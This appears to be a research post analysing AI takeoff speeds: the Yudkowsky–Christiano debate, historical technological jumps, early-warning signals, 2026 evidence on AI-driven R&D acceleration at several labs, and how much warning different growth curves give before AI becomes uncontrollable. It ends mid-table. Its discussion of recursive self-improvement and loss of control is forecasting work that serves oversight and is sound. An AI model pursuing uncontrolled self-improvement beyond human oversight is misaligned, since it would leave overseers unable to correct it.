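The best-known argument about whether takeoff will be smooth is between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* starts with Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, who expected AI to arrive gradually like the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. In 2021 Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra spent several hours looking for predictions on which the two views differed.

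Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times anything the world economy has sustained, so people would notice it. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth instead stays at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. He thought regulation and inertia would keep partly capable AI from having much economic effect, and that AI able to take over would not need the ordinary economy.

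Christiano argues that the path would be smoother because AI would get gradually better at improving AI before it could do research alone. It would overtake people as the main source of progress when its pace matched theirs. If it were already much faster than people by then, it would have overtaken them earlier. A large jump at that point would require AI to go from almost useless at research to far better than people without spending time at the levels in between.

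Christiano has written that he usually thinks in terms of models with a phase transition from exponential to hyperbolic growth. He expected the efficiency of AI to double about once a year while people did the research and about every six months once AI did most of it, and then to grow roughly hyperbolically.

A simpler equation shows how a transition can be both real and smooth:

dA/dt = h + sA

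In this model, people improve AI at a constant speed h, and AI adds sA to that speed, where A is its ability. At first people do almost all the work and A rises in nearly a straight line. Later AI does almost all of it and A grows exponentially. AI's contribution overtakes people's when sA equals h, and progress is then twice as fast as it would be with people alone. If A starts at zero, the speed of progress at time t is he^(st). This speed rises by the same percentage every year, so the model moves from the first regime to the second without an abrupt change.

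Yudkowsky objected that ability might not rise so evenly. He expected that AI would need at least one major design change, beyond making models like GPT-3 larger, before it could take off. Christiano saw no missing "core of generality" and expected larger models with modest adjustments to reach that point gradually. On Yudkowsky's view, AI might resemble an engine without a piston, which provides no power until someone fits one. But the first working steam engines were weak and inefficient, and engineers took generations to make them good, which fits Christiano's view better.

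Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued from evolution. Yudkowsky argued that if larger brains were enough for high intelligence, elephants or dinosaurs should have reached it first, since a large animal can support a big brain relatively easily. He concluded that human ancestors had better algorithms, which made extra brain tissue more valuable. Christiano replied that chimpanzees were already exceptionally intelligent, and that brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds, so the change began long before humans. The disagreement is hard to settle from one case, and natural selection was not directed at building intelligence, as the work of AI companies is.

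The two found few predictions to bet on, because both expected existing trends to continue in the short run. Each did name some evidence that would favour the other:

| Evidence for Yudkowsky's view, according to Christiano | Evidence for Christiano's view, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|
| Large breaks in the relationship between a model's size and its performance | A company preparing to build factories that can copy themselves |
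| AI that looks very capable but adds little economic value | Spending of about $10 trillion on a single AI project |
| Google automating its own work on a giant scale with little effect outside | |

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on one concrete disagreement, described in the post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. In July 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level, and a commenter on the post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

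The outcome was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast, so someone who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky at most twice as much as Christiano. Christiano had warned that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems with AI. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already do, and that the sixth was far beyond the systems' ability. The medal came surprisingly early, but it was poor evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

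### Jumps in past technologies

Other technologies can show how often progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridges to explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, that is 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. A jump counted as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand well outside it.

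| | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years | Robust jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

These figures overstate how often technology jumps, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Even so, trends averaged only about one large, robust jump per thousand years. The survey found no jump of ten years or more in its two AI trends, which were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition in 2012. The AlexNet result is weak evidence because it rests on only two earlier years of data.

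Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes ten events that produced robust jumps, each equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of new physics causing such a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice its power. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. But the survey found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so whether an invention counts as a jump can depend on the measure.

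The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is closer to what might happen with automated research. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liners, but planes could not cross the ocean until their range had grown to about 1,600 miles. Their speed improved in the meantime, so the first plane to make the crossing, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Range and speed had both improved gradually, but the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because planes could not set it until their range passed a threshold. AI could likewise become very fast at most research tasks before it can do the last one, and the effect of that speed would appear all at once when it could.

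Whether an advance counts as a jump can also depend on the curve used to predict it. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola that fitted the growth of warships and reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The hyperbola had described the trend well, but it failed soon after the *Great Eastern* was launched. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years.

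Some jumps also began a period of faster growth. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new ceramic set the record in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The invention of printing shortened the doubling time of book production from 104 years to 43. These changes in rate are better precedents for a new regime than a single large jump, but neither technology went on to improve itself.

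### Early-warning signals

Ecologists and physicists have looked for signs that a system is close to a threshold. The main one is *critical slowing down*, in which the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. With a gain of g, a fraction g of each disturbance survives into the next period, so recovery slows as g approaches 1. New disturbances then arrive before the old ones have faded, so the system also varies more, and each reading resembles the previous one more closely.

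| Fraction that survives each period (g) | Periods for a disturbance to halve | Variance, relative to that of the new disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The variance in the table is 1/(1 − g²). It rises almost fortyfold from the top row to the bottom, even though the disturbances stay the same size.

In 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues published a test of these signals in a lake. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish until the food web changed from one stable state to another, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete.

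The signals fail when the system doesn't approach its threshold slowly. A large shock can push it past the threshold from a safe distance, and a rapid change in conditions leaves no time to observe slower recovery. The signals can also give false alarms, because variance rises if the disturbances get larger for an unrelated reason. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings warned that researchers who look back only at systems that collapsed can mistake chance patterns for warnings. Slower recovery can precede a gentle change as well as a collapse, so researchers can't use it to predict what will happen after the threshold.

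Nobody appears to have published a test of these signals on AI progress as a whole. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* is loosely related because it tracks variation in a model's output, but it looks for transitions inside single networks as they train. Ecologists usually study systems that fluctuate around a steady state, whereas AI ability keeps rising, so an analyst would first have to subtract a trend. The result would depend on the curve chosen for that trend.

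There are also too few data points. The logistic fit by Ge and colleagues used 15 leading models. With 15 evenly spaced readings and a true g of 0.5, a rough 95 per cent interval for the estimate would run from 0.06 to 0.94, so an analyst could not tell whether the system was far from its threshold or very close to it. New models also arrive at irregular intervals, often with design changes much larger than the small disturbances the method requires.

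Fermi's approach was more direct. Below the threshold, the response to a steady source of neutrons is proportional to 1/(1 − g), so its reciprocal falls to zero as g approaches 1. Reactor engineers plot this reciprocal as they add fuel and extend the line to see where the reactor will become critical. An AI company could similarly try to measure how much further progress follows from a single improvement, such as a better coding tool, and how long those gains take to fade. If each new tool produced a longer run of further gains than the last, the loop would be getting stronger.

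That would work only if the loop strengthened gradually. If AI was already 10,000 times as fast as people at 99 per cent of the work, the tasks people still did would hold the measured response down until they were handed over to AI. The measurements could look stable right up to the handover. Finding that kind of threshold requires knowing which tasks AI still can't do and how fast it has become at the rest.

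## Signs of acceleration in 2026 data

Conflicting evidence from inside three AI companies became public in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February as it had previously. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, and two broad indices of AI ability show no break in trend comparable to OpenAI's.

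### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

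The main public evidence of acceleration is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. To explain that gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

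METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

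Readers can check little of this themselves. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

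Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how METR weighed, for example, a shortage of experimental compute against the gains from AI labour.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated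 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much AI would have to help

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI adds about 0.7 times the old rate and other causes add about 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, so the 80 per cent estimate applies to the current pace, not to how the acceleration began.

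In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. She measures AI ability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If each normally supplies half the growth and compute keeps growing at its old pace, efficiency has to grow three times as fast as before to double the total. If efficiency normally supplies two-thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. She did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

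Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to efficiency, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate of the boost needed today to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times.

The match between 10 and 12 only weakly supports the calculation, because other assumptions also fit the staff's figure. If labour supplies only a third of research effort, the boost must be the cube of the gain in efficiency, or 8 to 27 times. Cunningham and colleagues compared the staff's earlier report of a fourfold gain with their 15 per cent condition, but that report was very likely an overestimate. On Cotra's assumptions, a fourfold boost would make efficiency grow twice as fast and overall progress only 1.5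 times as fast.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's break

A change in training methods, rather than AI assistance, might explain the timing. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began that year, responded to METR's assessment by comparing companies. The highest ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but only because of OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the leading scores would be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Each company's slope has doubled only once, so Anthropic may have scaled up reasoning training a year after OpenAI.

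Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to this reading of the 2024 break. Several changes came within a few months of one another, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. An index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test, did not accelerate. The test allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

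METR expected growth in time horizons to slow once reinforcement learning used a large share of companies' compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the gain from reinforcement learning would then be a one-off shift, leaving the long-run trend less than a year ahead of where it would have been.

A large new model could produce a similar step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers this possibility for Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new tier of Anthropic models larger than Opus. If Anthropic used an unusually large amount of compute on it, later models might return to a slower pace as compute returned to its trend. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still describe a jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit that description, and including them raised the estimated acceleration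 from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the scores quite well. If the new slope began ten weeks after the jump, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, it was 1.69 times the old one. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old speed only recently. But the scores are uncertain enough that the pattern might be noise, and two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named hiring as one of the biggest causes of the speed-up.

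These alternatives are strongest for late 2025, when METR also sees other causes at work. They are weaker at explaining why the pace has stayed high. METR credits AI with the sustained pace, but its reasons are redacted, so outsiders cannot compare them with nostalgebraist's explanation.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's record, published on 22 November, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on benchmarks or reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and the lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and has fallen by about 14 per cent a year since.

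Loss hardly changed over almost all of the older record. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2's loss was close to that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because OpenAI's progress in that period came mainly from reasoning and other later training. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2's loss is far below GPT-5.2's, and an unreleased model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, has a still lower loss.

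The rival explanation is that two years of delayed research produced results at the same time. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years, so it also had unused computing capacity. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for several overlapping training runs of three or four months each. On this account, people fixed the pretraining problems, applied the ideas they had saved up and then trained larger models. gw doesn't claim this is certainly true but considers it the default explanation, to be kept unless another explains the data better.

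GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. This detail supports gw, since part of the 2026 fall in loss only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached by making a model bigger.

The two explanations predict different rates of decline in loss from here. At the rates that Cotra and Denain fitted, loss fell by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, and by about 0.10 in the following eight months, an average of about 0.045 a year over the whole period. If OpenAI was catching up on a backlog, the decline should slow to roughly that average once the backlog is gone. If AI is driving the faster decline, the rate should stay near 0.156 a year or increase. The causes could also overlap, since AI might have helped OpenAI work through the backlog faster.

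Part of the break could be a measurement error, as Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on only a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it splits text into fragments. Larger fragments are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and make the later acceleration look too large. The change could not by itself cause a sharp fall in 2026, because OpenAI made it two years earlier.

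A second company's loss curve could help to distinguish a general acceleration from a backlog at OpenAI. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss falls over time at both companies, as every model of takeoff would predict, so it is more useful to compare when the curves bend. If they bend at the same time, that would count against an explanation that depends on OpenAI's history. The heights of the curves matter less because each company tests different text.

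### Why the ability indices have no matching break

The ability scores of OpenAI's models have continued on their earlier trend, both on ECI and on MCI, an index that METR used in its own evaluations. A sudden, large improvement in how well the models predict text might be expected to make these scores rise faster.

On 5 December, METR's researchers proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. Pretraining loss does not measure this skill. A new model might therefore predict text much better than its predecessor but gain less from thinking at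 length, and the two differences could partly cancel in its benchmark scores.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but ability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. When the index began, a gain of roughly 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of time horizon. At that rate, the 22-point gap represents more than four doublings. The opposite case, in which loss improves but ability scores don't, is therefore less surprising. But the hypothesis still needs a direct test, such as comparing old and new models with the same limits on output.

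The capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November agrees with the indices. They evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research and found that time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which matches the tenfold yearly growth METR had already measured. That rate is consistent with a steep exponential that began earlier and doesn't require further acceleration in 2026. Because the update covers only public models, it would miss any acceleration that had so far appeared only inside the companies.

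Companies' records of everyday work give a less favourable picture. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared ECI-based forecasts with internal OpenAI and Google data on the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The forecast for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When the forecasts and company data covered the same models, the gaps were 33-fold and 41-fold.

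A constant gap would not affect the shape of growth. More relevantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and Naam discusses the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Even so, the finding is a reason not to conclude from METR's result for well-specified tasks that the pace of progress has doubled in everything AI does.

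### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

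In the same month, by contrast, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a discussion of how Google built Argon that AI development at the company was accelerating and that its models had begun to help build their successors. 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he cited the earlier Flash models as evidence. It also quotes Google's safety report on Argon, which describes AI agents as very useful assistants whose code people must still review.

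On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that he did not claim the self-improvement loop runs by itself, and lists the four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November.

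The October finding and the November statement can both be true. Suppose ideas have become so much harder to find that people alone would now make 30 per cent less progress a year than before, and AI makes up the difference. AI would then be a major factor in the company's progress, but the index would keep rising in a straight line. In semi-endogenous growth models, too, steady growth requires more and more research effort.

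The release schedule is also inconclusive. The four models had different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they were not successive generations, each building the next. Kavukcuoglu's statement also came six weeks after Argon, and AI's contribution may have grown in that time. A new reading of the internal index would be better evidence than either the schedule or the statement.

### Comparing the models with the data

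The main series disagree about whether progress sped up, when it did so and by how much:

| Series | Break | Speed after the break, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI | October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same analysis, all developers | October 2025 | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |
| ECI and MCI | none to match OpenAI's loss | – |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | none by October 2026 | – |

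An invented example can show what each model of growth would look like after a break. dprkay puts AECI's recent trend at 29 points a year, so its earlier trend was about 15. The index in the example rises at that same 15 points a year before the break. Each 2.7-fold increase in ability adds 6.5 points to the index, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in ability.

In the first case, a one-off step adds 7.5 points, and growth then continues at the old slope of 15 points a year. In the second, the slope doubles to 30 points a year and stays there. The hyperbola, with an m of 1.13, starts at 25 points a year and blows up after two years. The logistic curve starts at 32 points a year and levels off at 100 times the ability at the break.

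| Months after the break | One-off step | New constant slope | Hyperbola | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| 9 | 18.8 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 22.1 |
| 12 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 26.6 |
| 18 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 69.3 | 29.6 |
| 24 | 37.5 | 60.0 | infinite | 29.9 |

All four paths are within 1.2 points of one another after six months, and the last three are still within 1.4 points after nine months. For comparison, dprkay reports that the early and later versions of the same Anthropic model in METR's data differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points.

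The shape is even harder to detect than the gap between the curves. Suppose a company releases five models at equal intervals over nine months, and each score has a typical error of 3 points. A rough 95 per cent interval for the average slope would then be 10 points a year either way, narrow enough to tell a slope of 30 from one of 15. Over those months, the hyperbola's slope rises from 25 to 40 and the logistic curve's falls from 32 to 23. But the interval for the change in slope would be 67 points a year either way, far too wide to detect either change. Even with a typical error of 1 point, it would be 22 points a year either way, which is still too wide.

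A pure step is the easiest path to rule out because its slope soon returns to the old value. Doing so still takes more than a few months of data, since with three models in four months, the interval for the slope would be 25 points either way. AECI now has a year of data after its break, and the unreleased models are evidence against a step alone, but not against dprkay's combination of a jump and a smaller change in slope.

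A full year of data doesn't distinguish between the other three curves. A hyperbola that starts at 27 points a year and blows up after four years instead of two is only one point above the straight line at month 12. A logistic curve that starts at 30 points a year and has a ceiling at 10,000 times current ability is about a tenth of a point below the line. METR's figure of 1.9 therefore fits a faster exponential, an early blowup and the lower part of an S-curve about equally well.

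A doubled pace also does not show that the feedback loop sustains itself. If AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, it raises Anthropic's speed from about 1.2 to 1.9 times the old rate, a gain of about 60 per cent. A loop with 38 per cent of the critical strength needed to sustain itself would eventually produce the same gain. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate corresponds to strengths from 27 to 51 per cent. These figures are too low if the loop is still getting stronger or its full effect has yet to appear, a possibility that worries Cotra. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

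In the loss data, the same four shapes would appear upside down. A step would be a sudden drop followed by a return to the old slow decline, as gw's explanation suggests. With a new constant slope, loss would keep falling at 0.156 a year, while with a hyperbola it would at first fall ever more steeply. The fit by Cotra and Denain assumes two straight lines, so it can't distinguish these shapes. Loss also has a built-in floor, so a later slowdown in the series would be poor evidence for a ceiling on ability.

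### Data that would distinguish the models

More time would help most in telling the curves apart. In the example, after 18 months the hyperbola is 24 points above the constant slope and the logistic curve is 15 points below it. Both gaps would be visible even in noisy scores. Eighteen months after the break is April 2027 for Anthropic and August 2027 for OpenAI. Versions with a later blowup or a higher ceiling would take longer to distinguish.

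Analysts could look for the hyperbola with a method like the one Fermi's successors use for reactors. On an index where exponential growth is a straight line, the reciprocal of a hyperbola's slope falls steadily, reaching zero at the blowup. In the example, the slope is 25 points a year at the break, 50 after a year and 100 after 18 months, so the reciprocal falls from 0.04 to 0.02 and then 0.01. The reciprocal would stay level if the slope were constant, and would rise as a logistic curve flattened. Estimating it requires many scores, including scores for unreleased models, dated by when training finished rather than by public release.

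Loss data would be more useful if companies tested their models on the same large body of text and measured loss per character, which removes the effect of differences in how models split text. OpenAI could also test gw's explanation by publishing how much compute each model used and when researchers discovered the methods behind it. If most of the methods date from 2024 and 2025, the break came largely from a backlog of earlier discoveries.

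Companies could help show whether AI is causing the acceleration by publishing the dates on which their researchers first got to use each new model. If it is, progress should speed up some weeks or months after researchers get a much better model, and the delay should be similar each time. A more reliable test would be to give a new model to some randomly chosen research teams before others and compare their results. This would measure the effect on those teams, but not on the whole company if the teams all compete for the same chips.

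By Ord's theorem, a blowup requires generation time to keep shrinking, but none of the 2026 series measures generation time. gw estimates three or four months for a large training run and five or six between Spud and GPT-6.2, but these figures describe one generation at one company. If the next few generations took four months, then three, then two, with gains of the same size, that would be much better evidence for a hyperbola than another year at twice the old pace. If generation time stayed near five months, growth could still be extremely fast, but any further acceleration would have to come from larger gains in each generation.

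## How much warning each model gives

Several curves fit the 2026 data about equally well, but they leave very different amounts of time to act. Warning time depends on how fast ability grows between the first recognisable sign and the point of no return, and on whether anyone recognises the sign.

### A hyperbola gives notice that shrinks

On the hyperbola in the worked example, with an m of 1.2 and initial growth of 40 per cent a year, the time left before the blowup is 12.5/A^0.2 years:

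| Level of A | Growth rate at that level | Time left before the blowup | Time until A is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% a year | 12.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 10 | 63% | 7.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 100 | 100% | 5.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 | 159% | 3.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 | 252% | 2.0 years | 9 months |
| 1 million | 634% | 0.8 years | 3.5 months |

In the blowup model with m at 1.2, every tenfold rise in ability removes 37 per cent of the remaining time. An observer who knew m could use the blowup formula to calculate the time left from the growth rate alone. At this value of m, the time left is always about 7.7 times as long as the next doubling will take.

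In practice the observer has to estimate m from the way growth speeds up, so an error in the measured growth rate affects the estimate of the time left both directly and through m. If the estimate of growth at level 100 were a fifth too low, at 80 per cent, the observer would infer an m of 1.15 and 8.3 years left. If it were a fifth too high, at 120 per cent, the observer would infer an m of 1.24 and 3.5 years left.

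The deadline would also come well before the blowup. Suppose AI becomes impossible to control at level 10,000 and a law takes two years to pass and enforce. On an exponential that grows at 40 per cent a year, legislators could wait until A reached about 4,500, nearly half that level. On the hyperbola they would have to start at about 300, or 3 per cent of it, when AI would still look far from dangerous.

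MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to force hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They argue that people can't leave all of these decisions to later, more capable AI because some opportunities close early. If each tenfold rise in ability brought one such decision, the first and second would be 2.9 years apart on the hyperbola, but the fifth and sixth would be only five and a half months apart.

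### A logistic curve is fastest at half its ceiling

On a logistic curve, ability A grows at the rate kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. The derivative of that rate with respect to A is k(1 − 2A/K), which is positive until A reaches half the ceiling, so each year adds more than the last until then. In the worked example, with a ceiling of 100, growth peaks at about 10 points a year after 11.4 years. Someone who watched only the yearly gains would see no slowdown until after that peak.

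The percentage growth rate falls slowly from the start. It drops from 40 to 36 per cent over the first six years and is still 30 per cent in year 8.7, when A reaches a quarter of its ceiling. Real measurements of AI ability are far too noisy to show the drop from 40 to 36 per cent.

If the sign comes at level 10 and the danger begins at level 40, the logistic curve gives 4.4 years of warning, the exponential 3.5 and the hyperbola 1.9. Even the logistic curve reaches level 40 a year before its speed peaks, so a government that waited to see whether growth would level off would still be waiting when the danger began.

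### A threshold gives notice only to those who measure it

If AI research speeds up sharply when people hand over their last tasks, total output can look steady until the handover. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the original work at ten times human speed, and that speed rises tenfold each year. People keep the remaining tenth until year 3:

| Year | AI's speed at its own tasks, compared with people | Overall speed of research, compared with people alone |
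|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 2 | 1,000 times | 9.9 times |
| 3, after the handover | 10,000 times | 10,000 times |

Between years 1 and 2, overall research speeds up by only 8 per cent, which looks like the top of an S-curve. Someone who also tracked AI's speed at its own tasks would know that the handover would have a large effect, whenever it came. A fixed stock of chips for experiments would make the last figure much lower, but the output data would be just as misleading beforehand.

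A feedback loop whose gain rises steadily toward 1 could give years of notice. If the gain starts at 0.90 and rises by 0.01 every six months, it reaches 1 in five years. One unit of outside improvement leads to 10 units in total at the start, 20 after two and a half years and 100 after four and a half. The reciprocal of that total falls by the same amount every six months, so two accurate measurements would be enough to predict when the gain will reach 1, far fewer than the early-warning signals from ecology require.

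Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each ECI point has recently raised research productivity by about 9 per cent, which is the closest we have to such a measurement. The threshold is about 15 per cent. They think the figure is rising, but nobody outside the companies knows how fast, so we can't yet use it to predict a date.

### Simulations of takeoff

Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was one of the first detailed simulations used to put dates on takeoff. Davidson and Houlden (2025) explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that it covers hardware research and rising spending on chips as well as software, and that it includes the effects of partial automation. Partial automation provides the warning, because roughly three years pass between AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs and AI that could do all of them. The 20 per cent refers to what AI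 is able to do, so if businesses adopted AI slowly, employment figures would not show the start of the three years.

Davidson and Houlden start their own simulation later, when AI can already do all AI research. An AI company can then replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses to check that the work is safe or legal. Software improves according to the same equation as in growth theory, and three uncertain numbers drive the results:

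- Full automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8.
- The return to research, r, is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This range already allows for the fixed supply of experimental compute.
- Software can become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before it reaches its limits.

When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic at first. Each doubling of software lowers r by a fixed amount, so progress eventually slows and stops at the ceiling.

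The results give the chance of fitting several years of AI progress, at recent rates, into a much shorter period. The last column shows what the same range of initial speed-ups would imply if the pace never changed after full automation:

| Progress | Simulated chance | Chance at a constant pace |
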